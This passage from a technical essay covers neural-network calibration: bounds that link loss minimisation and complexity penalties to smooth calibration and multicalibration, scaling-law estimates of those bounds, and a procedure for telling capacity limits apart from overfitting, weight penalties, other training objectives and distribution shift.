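If extra layers would barely lower the loss, the smaller network's optimum must already have a small smooth calibration error. For log loss and logit maps, an improvement of 0.001 nats means this error is at most about 0.022, and an improvement of 0.1 nats means it is at most about 0.22. A large improvement doesn't show that the smaller network is miscalibrated, because the extra layers might instead have helped distinguish inputs.

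The overlapping uniforms illustrate the inequality. The best allowed correction of the linear logit is flat in the middle and straight on each side, and a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute it exactly. Moving from the linear model to that network lowers the achievable loss by 0.078 nats, more than the gap of 0.042.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2024) use a related argument in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They show that, for all but a bounded number of network sizes, minimising squared loss over all networks of that size gives calibration within groups of inputs.

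### Putting a price on complexity

Instead of fixing the size of the network, one can allow any size and charge for it. Let μ(f) measure the complexity of f, and suppose that applying a smooth recalibration map raises μ by at most 1. The number of layers would be an example, if one layer were enough to compute the map. Claim 5.1 in the 2023 paper concerns the predictor f* that minimises

E[(y − f(x))²] + λ μ(f)

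over a family that is closed under these maps, where λ is the price of one unit of complexity. The claim is that the post-processing gap of f* is at most λ, so its smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

The proof compares f* with a corrected version, κ(f*). Since f* has the lowest total cost,

loss(f*) + λ μ(f*) ≤ loss(κ(f*)) + λ μ(κ(f*)) ≤ loss(κ(f*)) + λ μ(f*) + λ.

Cancelling λ μ(f*) leaves loss(f*) ≤ loss(κ(f*)) + λ. A correction therefore can't reduce the loss by more than λ, because adding it would then have lowered the sum of loss and penalty. With a penalty of 0.0001 per layer, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, and with a penalty of 0.04 it is at most 0.2. A large penalty is one way to describe a capacity limit, and the guarantee weakens as the penalty grows.

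Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, point out that Claim 5.1 uses an abstract measure of complexity and the population loss, which nobody can minimise directly. They prove a counterpart for training on a finite sample with an ordinary penalty on the squared size of the function. If the family is closed, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most the square root of λ plus the optimisation error, which is the gap between the penalised loss that training reached and the lowest possible one. The bound on new data adds a term that measures how easily the family can fit random labels and another that shrinks as the sample grows.

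They also warn that closure may be too restrictive in practice, and they check whether it holds for kernel ridge regression, which forecasts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for similarity. With the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), closure holds for one input variable but fails for two or more. With the Gaussian kernel, it fails even for one. The one-variable case is still useful because recalibrating another model's forecasts is a one-variable problem.

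### Calibration without closure

Closure is sufficient for a calibrated optimum but not necessary. Logistic regression isn't closed, yet its population optimum is calibrated when the true logit has the form the model assumes. The optimum can also be calibrated when the true logit has a different form, as with the two normal distributions that differ only in variance.

Let f* be the population optimum, and let κ* replace each of its forecasts with the outcome frequency among cases that receive that forecast. Then f* is calibrated exactly when the family contains κ*(f*). If the family contains κ*(f*), then κ*(f*) cannot have a lower loss than f*, so f* must already be calibrated. Conversely, if f* is calibrated, κ*(f*) is just f*, which is in the family. Checking this condition requires knowing the optimum. Closure is a stronger condition, but one can often check it from the architecture alone,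 whatever the data.

A family that is not closed may also approximate its corrections well enough. Fujisawa and Futami prove this for kernels that can approximate any continuous function, including the Laplace and Gaussian kernels. With a small penalty and enough data, the smooth calibration error is still small, although their bound shrinks more slowly with sample size than it does under closure. In their experiments with one input variable, the error fell as the sample grew. They also found that with a very large penalty, kernel logistic regression collapsed to the base rate and its calibration error went towards zero. A heavier penalty can therefore improve calibration by removing information from the forecasts, even though a bound of √λ grows with the penalty.

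Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, do without closure in a different way. If training makes the slopes of the log loss, f − y, small, or at least uncorrelated with smooth functions of the logit, then the dual smooth calibration error is also small. They apply this to gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding small decision trees one at a time. If the depth of each tree is at least the number of input variables, their bound on the lowest training error reached so far shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

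For networks with one hidden layer, Futami and Nitanda need a much stronger assumption, that the features available at the start of training can separate the two classes in the training data with a margin. They then prove that the forecasts come close to the training labels. This is far more than calibration requires, and it gives little help with data like the middle band of the overlapping uniforms, where the labels are coin tosses. They acknowledge that the margin assumption is strong, and that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice without meeting the paper's condition on depth.

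### From the theorems to trained networks

None of these results proves that a deep network trained in the usual way has a small post-processing gap. Błasiok and colleagues consider it plausible for well-trained networks and offer three informal reasons:

- **Training may favour simple functions.** If gradient descent behaves as though it were charging for complexity, and a recalibration map adds little complexity, then something like Claim 5.1 should apply.
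- **Developers choose the architecture.** If one more layer would clearly lower the test loss, a developer trying to build the best possible network would probably have added it. The final network should then have little to gain from a map that one more layer could compute.
- **The correction is easy to learn.** A smooth function of a single number is a simple thing for a network to represent, so gradient descent may find any worthwhile correction during ordinary training.

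The argument about developers is the weakest for small networks. A developer who needs a model to fit in a phone's memory may have to leave out a layer that would lower the loss. The other two arguments don't depend on the developer being free to choose the network's size, but they do depend on the network having spare capacity. A small network may have no spare units for the correction, and even a perfect optimiser would then leave it miscalibrated if freeing units raised the loss more than the correction lowered it.

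The theorems concern expected loss on the population, whereas training lowers loss on the training set. A network can reach a point where no recalibration map would lower its training loss but a simple one would lower its loss on new data. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, could still lower the loss at the point of lowest validation loss, where training is usually stopped. This is consistent with the theorems, which would predict miscalibration wherever recalibration could lower the expected loss, but it counts against assuming that ordinary training leaves no loss for recalibration to save.

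Berta and colleagues conclude that training doesn't have to remove the loss that recalibration could save. They stop where the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrate the chosen network. This gave a lower test loss than the usual stopping rule across several architectures and kinds of data.

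## How much larger a network must be to hold its own recalibration

For any fixed size limit, a network's recalibrated version may exceed the limit, because computing the correction takes extra units. Błasiok and colleagues (2024) count those units and prove that, at all but a limited number of sizes, adding them would barely lower the loss, so recalibrating the best network of such a size would help little.

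### Auditors and groups

The corrections in their theorem can depend on the input as well as the forecast, so the result covers more than calibration. An auditor is a function c(x, f(x)) with values between −1 and 1, and the predictor's violation on that auditor is

|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]|.

A predictor is multicalibrated if its violation is small on every auditor in a chosen class. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination. Here the auditors are all the functions that a ReLU network with k units can compute from x and f(x).

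Auditors that don't depend on x test ordinary calibration. Ten units can compute any continuous curve made of nine straight pieces, and each function in the definition of smooth calibration error is within 0.06 of some such curve. So if the violation is at most 0.1 for every ten-unit auditor, the smooth calibration error is at most about 0.16.

An auditor that is 1 on some group of inputs and 0 elsewhere tests whether the average forecast in that group is right. Its violation is the group's share of all cases times the average error in the group. A violation of 0.1 therefore allows an average error of 0.2 in a group that holds half the cases, and any average error in a group that holds a tenth of them.

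The base-rate weather forecaster is calibrated but not multicalibrated. Its forecast of 0.5 is too low by 0.4 on grey mornings and too high by 0.4 on clear ones, so the violation is 0.4 for the auditor that equals 1 on grey mornings and −1 on clear ones.

### The cost and benefit of one correction

Let β be the violation before taking the absolute value, and correct the forecast to

h(x) = clip(f(x) + β · c(x, f(x))),

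where clip moves any value outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. Expanding the square, as in the proof for smooth recalibration maps, shows that the squared loss falls by at least 2β² − β²E[c²]. Since c² is at most 1, this is at least β². For the base-rate forecaster, adding 0.4 on grey mornings and subtracting 0.4 on clear ones gives the informed forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. The squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a saving of exactly 0.4².

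If f has n units and c has k, the corrected network needs n + k + 2. It computes f with the original n units and feeds the result to the auditor's k units. Two more units do the clipping, because

clip(z) = ReLU(z − ReLU(z − 1)).

### Counting the unlucky sizes

Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared loss that networks with n units can reach or approach. It lies between 0 and 1, and it can't rise with n because a larger network can always copy a smaller one. Call a size n unlucky if adding k + 2 units would lower OPT by more than α.

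Suppose k = 10 and α = 0.01, so that a correction takes 12 units. Among the sizes 1, 13, 25, 37 and so on, each unlucky size gives a separate fall in loss of more than 0.01. The total fall is at most 1, so this sequence contains at most 100 unlucky sizes. Twelve such sequences cover all the sizes, so at most 1,200 sizes are unlucky.

At every other size, the best network has a violation of at most 0.1 on every ten-unit auditor. If the violation on some auditor were larger, adding 12 units to correct it would lower the loss by more than 0.01, which is possible only at an unlucky size.

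Theorem 1.2 is the general result that, for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every n-unit network whose loss is within ε of OPT(n) has a violation of at most √(α + ε) on every k-unit auditor. The network's loss may still be far above the loss of the true probabilities.

The theorem's limit of 1,200 unlucky sizes is higher than necessary. A single unit can forecast a constant 0.5, which has a squared loss of 0.25, so beyond size zero the loss can fall by at most 0.25 in total, and there are at most 300 unlucky sizes. But the theorem doesn't identify them. If a task suddenly becomes solvable at a million units, the 12 sizes just below a million may all be unlucky. Capping violations at a stricter 0.01 requires an α of 0.0001, which raises the theorem's limit from 1,200 to 120,000.

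Błasiok and colleagues extend the theorem to log loss by letting the auditor correct the logit. The corrected logit needs no clipping, so correcting a violation of β adds only k + 1 units, and it lowers the log loss by at least 2β². A constant logit of zero has a log loss of ln 2, so the loss can fall by at most ln 2 in total. At most (k + 1) ln 2 / α sizes are therefore unlucky, and at every other size the violation is at most √((α + ε)/2). With k = 10, α = 0.01 and no training error (ε = 0), at most 762 sizes are unlucky and the violation at the others is at most 0.071.

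### The slope of the loss curve

For a network at its population optimum, the proof gives a bound at each size without any counting:

- Squared loss: violation² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2).
- Log loss: 2 · violation² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 1), with OPT now the lowest log loss.

A network of any size, however small, must be well calibrated if adding a few units would barely reduce its loss. If the loss is still falling steeply as units are added, even a huge network has no such guarantee.

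The overlapping uniforms example illustrates both cases. Logistic regression is a one-unit network, and its log loss of 0.424 is 0.078 above the floor that three units can approach. This gap bounds the violation at √(0.078/2), or about 0.197. The actual violation can reach 0.118, with an auditor that equals 1 where forecasts are too low and −1 where they are too high. Once a network has three units, adding more cannot lower the loss further, so only networks with one or two units are a problem.

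### What a scaling law implies

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. It therefore gives a rough idea of the slope for language models. The best-known one comes from the "Chinchilla" experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published figure and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

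loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

With unlimited data, the last term vanishes, and the middle term is the loss due to limited network size. The table below shows the results of substituting that term into the log-loss bound. This calculation is only a heuristic and does not appear in either paper.

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size (nats) | Saved by 1% more parameters | Violation bound, auditor 1% of the network's size | Violation bound, auditor of 1 million parameters |
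|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.796 | 0.0027 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 10⁹ | 0.357 | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 0.0079 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.160 | 0.00055 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.072 | 0.00025 | 0.011 | 0.00035 |

Adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss about one-eleventh as much at 10¹¹ parameters as at 10⁸, so the bound, which depends on the square root of that reduction, is about 3.3 times tighter. The original constants give almost the same bounds, 0.036 at 10⁸ and 0.011 at 10¹¹, because the two fits differ mainly in the constant and the data term. Researchers still use these runs; *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), for example, fits a formula in width, depth and data to 245 of them.

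There are several reasons not to take the bounds literally:

- **Extrapolation.** The largest model in the experiments had a little over 16 billion parameters, so the last row lies outside the data.
- **A smooth curve.** Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss only to within about 0.01, which is larger than any saving in the table. A fitted power law would also hide a sudden drop in loss, and so would hide an unlucky size.
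- **Different networks.** The theorem counts units and assumes that they can be wired together freely. A language model with 1% more parameters is usually a little wider or deeper throughout, and it may not be able to compute the smaller model plus an auditor.
- **Imperfect training.** The law describes networks that someone trained, whose losses may be some way above the lowest possible for their size.

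The theorem also covers only two outcomes, while a language model chooses among many tokens. But the same bound applies to the total probability of any fixed set of tokens. Adding the same amount to all their logits changes the log loss just as in the two-outcome case, with the event being that the next token is in the set. The bound is useless for a rare token, though. If a token appears once in a thousand positions and the model gets that overall frequency right, the violation can't exceed 0.002 anyway.

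### Larger networks and finer groups

In the last column of the table, the auditor stays at a million parameters, and the bound falls by a factor of about 100 as the network grows from 10⁸ to 10¹¹ parameters. For a group that holds a tenth of the cases, the bound of 0.037 at 10⁸ parameters allows an average error of 0.37, while the bound at 10¹¹ allows only 0.0035. The guarantee therefore becomes meaningful for much smaller groups.

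A larger network can also meet the same bound against larger auditors. On the fitted curve, the bound of 0.037 holds against auditors of one million parameters when the network has 10⁸ parameters, and against auditors of about 12 billion when it has 10¹¹. Larger auditors can pick out groups that smaller ones can't, such as texts that contain a particular kind of reasoning error. For a fixed tolerance, the permitted auditor size grows roughly as N^1.35, faster than the network's size N.

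At some sizes, a network can even pass tests by circuits larger than itself. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove that for any yes-or-no function of n bits, there is a predictor of some size s whose forecasts pass every test by circuits of size up to s¹⁰⁰, within a tolerance of 0.1. They say an earlier construction implicitly contains the result. The current version of their paper is *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025). Circuits that large can compute the predictor's own forecasts, so the tests include tests of calibration.

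Earlier papers had argued that a predictor must be larger than the tests it passes. Those arguments don't apply to Dwork and Tankala's result, because they let s depend on the function to be predicted. The idea, as with unlucky sizes, is that accuracy can make only a limited number of large jumps as the size grows. But their upper limit on s is n to the power 10³⁰⁰, so the result doesn't directly apply to networks anyone could build.

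### Many sizes really can be unlucky

Błasiok and colleagues could not show that their count is the best possible for neural networks, but they nearly show it for a simpler family, the juntas. An n-junta is a function that depends on only n of its m input bits. Combining an n-junta with a k-junta auditor gives a function of at most n + k bits, so the same counting proof applies, with at most k/α unlucky sizes. These auditors use the input but not the forecast, and a predictor with small violations on all of them is called multiaccurate, a weaker property than multicalibration.

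For the lower bound, let the label be the majority vote of m random bits. A predictor that reads at most m − k of them leaves k bits unread. The majority of those k bits is independent of the forecast but correlated with the label, so the predictor's violation on it is more than √(k/m)/π. With 111 bits and k = 11, this is just over 0.1. Every size from 0 to 100 therefore fails the tolerance of 0.1, while the upper bound allows 1,100 failing sizes. In general there can be at least k/(6π²α) failing sizes, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor of about 59.

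These are failures of calibration on groups, not of ordinary calibration. Any recalibration of an n-junta depends on the same n bits, so the family of n-juntas is closed under recalibration and its log-loss optimum is calibrated at every size. The construction shows that closure under composition alone can't guarantee a much smaller limit on the number of sizes that fail, but it doesn't show that neural networks fail at anywhere near 1,200 sizes.

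### Avoiding unlucky sizes

There are at most 1,200 unlucky sizes, so a developer who picks a size uniformly at random from the first million has at most a 0.12% chance of picking an unlucky one.

A price on complexity, as in Claim 5.1 of the 2023 paper, removes the problem altogether. Here Błasiok and colleagues charge for each unit, and show that if a network minimises

squared loss + α n / (k + 2)

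over all networks of all sizes, its violation on every k-unit auditor is at most √α. With k = 10 and α = 0.01, the price is 1/1,200 per unit, and the chosen network has at most 1,200 units, since a larger one would cost more than forecasting zero everywhere. They compare the price to the cost of running a large network. A developer who pays for every unit has a reason to continue past a steep part of the loss curve and stop where it flattens.

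Training a second network is another way to check the slope. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, do this for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Their procedure picks a size at random, then finds the networks with the lowest next-token log loss at that size and at a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4w), it keeps the smaller network. Otherwise it tries a larger size. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough.

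Given the same preceding text, no recurrent network of bounded size can then distinguish w tokens generated by the smaller network from w real ones with an advantage above ε. This is again because a successful test could be built into a slightly larger network to lower its loss. With w = 1, the tests compare predicted and actual frequencies of tokens in groups of contexts. Their input is text, not the model's probabilities, so passing them is closer to multiaccuracy than to calibration. In the proof, the network's running time can grow exponentially with w.

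### Which corrections the family must contain

A theorem about networks of every possible wiring is of limited use to someone with a particular model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, call the result of Błasiok and colleagues non-constructive, because it doesn't say which auditors a given network is calibrated against. They instead study a procedure that repeatedly fits a new model to the input and the previous model's forecast u, and stops when no new model lowers the squared loss by more than a set amount. What the final forecasts satisfy depends on the corrections that the new models can express:

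- If they can add any multiple of an auditor b(x) to u, the result is multiaccurate.
- If they can also restrict that correction to forecasts in a chosen interval, the result is multicalibrated once the final forecasts are rounded.

A free output layer gives only the weaker guarantee, because it can't correct forecasts between, say, 0.5 and 0.8 without changing others. The stronger guarantee requires a model that can express more corrections, and such models also need more training data.

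### What training does not guarantee

Błasiok and colleagues stress that their theorem is about what networks can represent. It doesn't show whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, will find a network near the lowest loss for its size, or how many examples that would take. They note that the result carries over to a finite training set if it has enough examples relative to the number of parameters, but they consider current bounds of this kind too loose to explain how networks perform in practice. They think the theorem is more relevant to single-pass training that comes near a minimum of the population loss.

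Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, replace the assumption about the slope with a measurement. They correct an existing model by fitting many small decision trees that split on its forecast and on group membership, with squared loss. They prove that the multicalibration error of the result, after rounding, is at most

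√(loss that a second round of fitting would save + loss added by rounding).

They then ran the second round on census, image and text datasets and report that the saving was always small.

The models they started from were often poorly calibrated within groups, even though training had lowered their loss. The evidence for this is mixed. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested models from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Jin and colleagues cite them as finding that correcting for groups has a limited effect on tabular data.

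Poor calibration within groups doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem. In one of Jin and colleagues' tasks, an image network classified skin lesions, and the groups were based on records of the patient's age, sex and body part. If a patient's age can't be determined from the photograph, no auditor given only the photograph can identify the age group, and a lower loss on photographs doesn't guarantee calibration within that group at any network size.

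## Telling a capacity limit from overfitting and other causes

A small network can be miscalibrated for reasons other than its size. It may have overfitted, or the developer may have penalised large weights, used an objective other than log loss, or tested the network on a different kind of data from the training set. A larger network trained the same way could then be just as badly calibrated. Miscalibration caused by a capacity limit differs because it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the output layer is unconstrained, adjusting the temperature can't reduce it either.

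### Overfitting

In the extreme case of overfitting, a network has memorised its training labels. It can then lower its training loss further only by moving its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes it nearly certain about new cases too. If it gets 10% of those wrong, its ECE on new data is about 0.10, the same as its error rate, while its ECE on the training data is close to zero.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separate the two quantities:

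test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

In one experiment, networks were trained to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. Some networks were trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times. Others were trained on a million different images once each, which leaves little room for overfitting.

A small Vision Transformer, an image network built from attention layers, shows the effect when trained on the repeated images. Before the 1,000th batch, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test data, although its test error was still above 20%. It then became overconfident, with most of its forecasts rising to 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032, the training ECE was approaching zero and the test ECE was close to the test error. When the network was trained on fresh images, the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide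 range of test errors.

Across six types of architecture, the calibration gap stayed below the gap between test error and training error throughout training. Carrell and colleagues present this as an empirical regularity with exceptions, not a theorem. Where it holds, it gives a rough check for overfitting. Suppose a small network has a training error of 20%, a test error of 22% and a test ECE of 0.10. The calibration gap is then at most 0.02, so the training ECE must be at least 0.08, and overfitting can't be the main cause. (This use of the regularity is an inference, not something the paper tests.)

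*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that a network's expected binned calibration error is similar on training data and new data if the network behaves similarly on both, in a strong sense that covers its inputs, outputs and labels together.

These results apply less to narrow networks than the term "underparameterized" suggests. Carrell and colleagues use it for the same large network trained on fresh images, not for a network with few units. A large network that is still inaccurate may have plenty of spare capacity to correct its forecasts, but a narrow one may not. They also expect smaller models to be better calibrated because they overfit less, but that should hold only until the network becomes too small to represent those corrections. For example, logistic regression on the overlapping uniforms with unlimited data has an ECE of 0.118 on both training and test data, with no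 gap between them.

### Calibration while training is under way

A training ECE well above zero doesn't prove a capacity limit either, because ECE can rise and fall during training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10. They tracked its ECE and its sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. Both were small at the start, rose together as training became less stable, and later fell.

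The table shows the correlation between ECE and sharpness, averaged over four learning rates. The optimisers are different rules for updating the weights. SAM moves the weights toward flat regions of the loss, and Muon evens out the size of updates in different directions.

| Optimiser | Correlation on training data | Correlation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
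| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Late in training, the link follows from log loss itself. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, its training ECE is the average amount by which its confidence falls short of 1. With two classes, a case whose correct logit exceeds the other by m has a shortfall of e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as m grows. Morosini and colleagues prove that the average of e^(−m) bounds the training ECE from both sides, up to factors that depend on the number of classes. The same average bounds sharpness from above if the logits don't respond too strongly to the weights. This argument doesn't explain the correlation earlier in training as fully. The near-zero test correlations for AdamW and Muon also show that sharpness doesn't reliably indicate calibration on new data.

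In a second experiment, more directly relevant to capacity, Morosini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 (a small image network) with log loss and four optimisers. Its test ECE was 0.081 with stochastic gradient descent, 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with AdamW and 0.020 with SAM. A capacity limit can't explain the fourfold difference between stochastic gradient descent and SAM, because the architecture was the same each time, and so were the model family and its population optimum.

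They then added two penalties to the loss, one on how much the forecast changes under small alterations to the image and one on how steeply the margin m varies with the image. With Muon, the test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019, and accuracy rose slightly. So a network of this size could be much better calibrated than ordinary training made it.

### Small samples with a correct model

Overconfidence can occur without memorisation. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei, Wang and Xiong prove that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even when the true logit is a weighted sum of the features and the training cases far outnumber the parameters. There is no capacity limit here, because the model can represent the true probabilities exactly.

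Their proof assumes independent, normally distributed features. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the fitted weights and θ the angle between them. Among cases with forecast p, the event then happens with frequency

E[σ(a · logit(p) + b · Z)], where a = cos θ · ‖w‖/‖ŵ‖ and b = ‖w‖ sin θ.

Z is a standard normal variable that represents the part of the true logit that the fitted weights miss because their direction is slightly wrong. Noise also tends to make the fitted weights too long, so a is below 1. Both effects pull the true frequency towards 1/2.

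With d features and n training cases, the excess at forecast p is approximately C_p · d/n when d/n is small. For a true logit with a standard deviation of 1, evaluating their formulas gives a C_p of about 1.44 at a forecast of 0.75 and 1.34 at 0.9. Events forecast at 0.9 therefore happen about 88.7% of the time with 100 cases per feature, and about 83% of the time with 20. The ECE is roughly 0.96 · d/n, or about 0.01 with 100 cases per feature, less than a tenth of the ECE in the overlapping-uniforms example.

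If the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows, random errors of order 1/√n can push the forecasts either way. Consistent overconfidence appears when the number of features and the sample grow together, and it depends on the shape of the sigmoid. Bai and colleagues constructed another curve that gives slight underconfidence, but only for forecasts between about 0.50 and 0.51.

They also tried to separate the effect of sampling error from that of a wrong model. They fitted logistic regression to 25,000 images, with 3,072 features each, from five CIFAR-10 classes, and then drew new labels from the fitted model's probabilities. A second logistic regression trained on these labels could represent the true probabilities exactly, but it was still overconfident, and more so than the model trained on the real labels.

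A simple map can correct most of this kind of error. At 100 cases per feature, dividing the logits by about 1.07 would remove nearly all of it, according to the formula above. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that a correction based on the angle θ calibrates a linear classifier as the numbers of features and cases grow together. They also identify conditions under which Platt scaling converges to the same forecasts.

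### Weight penalties and unfinished training

Many developers add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Suppose the training objective is the log loss plus (λ/2)‖v‖², where v is the vector of output weights and the constant b carries no penalty. At the optimum, the slope in each weight is zero:

E[(f(x) − y) · hⱼ(x)] + λvⱼ = 0.

Without the penalty, the errors were uncorrelated with every feature. Now each feature keeps some correlation. Multiplying each condition by vⱼ, adding them up and using E[f(x) − y] = 0 for the constant gives

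E[(f(x) − y) · g(x)] = −λ‖v‖².

The left side is the derivative of the log loss, at a = 1, with respect to a factor a that multiplies all logits. It is negative whenever the output weights are not all zero, so making the logits larger lowers the loss, and the best temperature is below 1. Because the second derivative of the log loss in a is at most E[g(x)²]/4, using the best temperature lowers the log loss by at least 2λ²‖v‖⁴/E[g(x)²].

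The weather example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the only feature is 1 on grey mornings and −1 on clear ones, so that a weight of 2.197 gives the informed forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. A penalty with λ = 0.072 shrinks the weight to 1.386, and the forecasts become 0.8 and 0.2. The family still contains a perfect forecaster, but its penalized loss is higher than that of the model with the smaller weight. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.63 restores the informed forecasts and lowers the log loss by 0.037 nats.

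The expectations in this derivation are over the data used in the objective. In practice that is the training sample, so the best temperature on that sample is below 1. On new data, overfitting raises the best temperature and the penalty lowers it, and either effect can be larger. Clarté and colleagues found that logistic regression on a limited sample moves from overconfidence to underconfidence as the penalty grows, and that choosing the penalty by log loss gives better calibration than choosing it by error rate.

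Even choosing the penalty by log loss doesn't necessarily give the best-calibrated model. Berta and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of logistic regression with many features, that the penalty that minimises calibration error differs from the one that minimises refinement error. *Think before you shrink* (2023) similarly warns that, in small samples, penalties tuned by cross-validation generally improve predictions but may worsen calibration. It attributes this partly to the bias that any penalty introduces and partly to tuning for prediction error.

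Stopping training early can leave a network underconfident on its training data, just as a penalty can. In gradient descent with very small steps, ½‖v‖² grows at a rate of −E[(f(x) − y) · (g(x) − b)]. If the average forecast already matches the base rate and the output weights are still growing, then E[(f(x) − y) · g(x)] is negative, and a temperature below 1 would lower the training loss. This result is derived for idealised gradient descent, not taken from a reported experiment, and optimisers such as AdamW may behave differently.

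### Other objectives

A network can be miscalibrated because its objective favors forecasts other than the true probabilities. Absolute error, for example, pushes forecasts to 0 or 1.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes forecasts underconfident at the population optimum. It replaces the label y with (1 − ε)y + ε/2, so the forecast that minimizes expected loss for an event with probability q is (1 − ε)q + ε/2. With ε = 0.1, that forecast is 0.95 for a certain event and 0.86 for an event with probability 0.9. On a small sample, this underconfidence may usefully offset overfitting. Further training of language models on ratings or rewards also changes the objective.

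Morosini and colleagues report that networks trained with mean squared error were systematically underconfident, with a high ECE. They attribute this to squared error not being a proper loss, but it is strictly proper when it compares probabilities with outcomes. The underconfidence may have arisen because the loss compared the network's raw outputs with targets of 1 and 0, and a softmax then turned those outputs into probabilities. With ten classes, even a perfect fit would then give the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or about 0.23.

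### Testing on different data

A predictor can be calibrated on one distribution and miscalibrated on another. Suppose the informed weather forecaster moves to a town where it rains on only 20% of days. Rainy days still begin with a grey morning 90% of the time, and dry days 10%. But rain now follows grey mornings 69% of the time, down from 90%, and clear mornings 2.7% of the time, down from 10%.

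The average forecast in the new town is 0.31, but it rains on only 20% of days. Lowering every logit by 1.386 restores calibration, but dividing the logits by a temperature does not. A larger network trained on data from the old town would have the same error, because the informed forecasts were already the best possible there.

### Signatures of each cause

Each row of the table assumes a free output layer and a single cause, and only the row for penalties includes a penalty. Carrell and colleagues observed the pattern for overfitting. The other rows are mostly inferences from the mechanisms above, not results of experiments designed to tell the causes apart. "Held-out" means new cases from the same distribution as the training data.

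| Cause | Training data | Held-out data | Best held-out temperature | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Miscalibrated | Equally miscalibrated | 1 | A larger family or a curved map |
| Overfitting or small sample | Nearly calibrated | Usually overconfident | Usually above 1 | More data |
| Penalty on output weights | Underconfident | Underconfident, unless overfitting outweighs it | Below 1, with the same exception | A smaller penalty |
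| Output weights still growing | Usually underconfident | Similar if there is little overfitting | Usually below 1 | Longer training |
| Objective other than log loss | Depends on the objective | Similar if there is little overfitting | Often not 1 | Training on log loss |
| Different test distribution | Calibrated | Calibrated, but not on the new data | 1 on held-out data | Recalibration on the new data |

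The capacity row describes a network at its population optimum. A small network trained on few examples can show a mixture of patterns, and label smoothing can leave a curved error that resembles the error from a capacity limit.

### A test procedure

The procedure proposed below combines the checks. It is based on the results above, but none of the papers tests it as a whole.

1. Compare calibration on training data and on held-out data. Use the same number of cases for both, because binned ECE is biased. With 1,000 cases in 15 equally full bins, even a perfectly calibrated model that forecasts around 0.8 would typically show an ECE of about 0.04. If only the held-out data show miscalibration, overfitting is the likely cause. If both look fine but forecasts fail in use, the distribution has probably changed.

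2. Fit a temperature and a constant shift to the logits, once on the training data and once on half of the held-out data. A training temperature clearly different from 1 means that the output layer is not at its log-loss optimum, so check for a penalty, unfinished training or another objective. If the training temperature is 1 but the held-out temperature is above 1, overfitting is more likely.

3. Fit a flexible map to the same half of the held-out data, and use the other half to measure how much log loss it saves beyond the temperature and shift. Isotonic regression, which finds the best map that never reverses the order of forecasts, is one option, but its outputs need to stay away from exactly 0 and 1. A small saving may be noise: fitting k free numbers to n cases typically costs about k/(2n) nats on new data.

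4. Remove any penalty and refit the output layer with log loss on as much new data as possible, keeping the earlier layers fixed. If the saving from the flexible map disappears, the family was large enough to represent better-calibrated forecasts. If it remains, the features may be inadequate because the network is too small, or because training found poor ones.

5. Widen or deepen the network, keeping the data and objective the same, and train it until its loss stops improving. If the larger network can compute the corrected forecasts, its lowest achievable loss must be at least as far below the old one as the map's saving. If a well-trained larger network improves by less than that, the problem is probably not capacity, although its training may also have missed the better solution. If the training loss falls but the held-out loss rises, the larger network is overfitting, and the comparison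 needs more data before it can settle anything about size.

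## Next-token calibration in language models of different sizes

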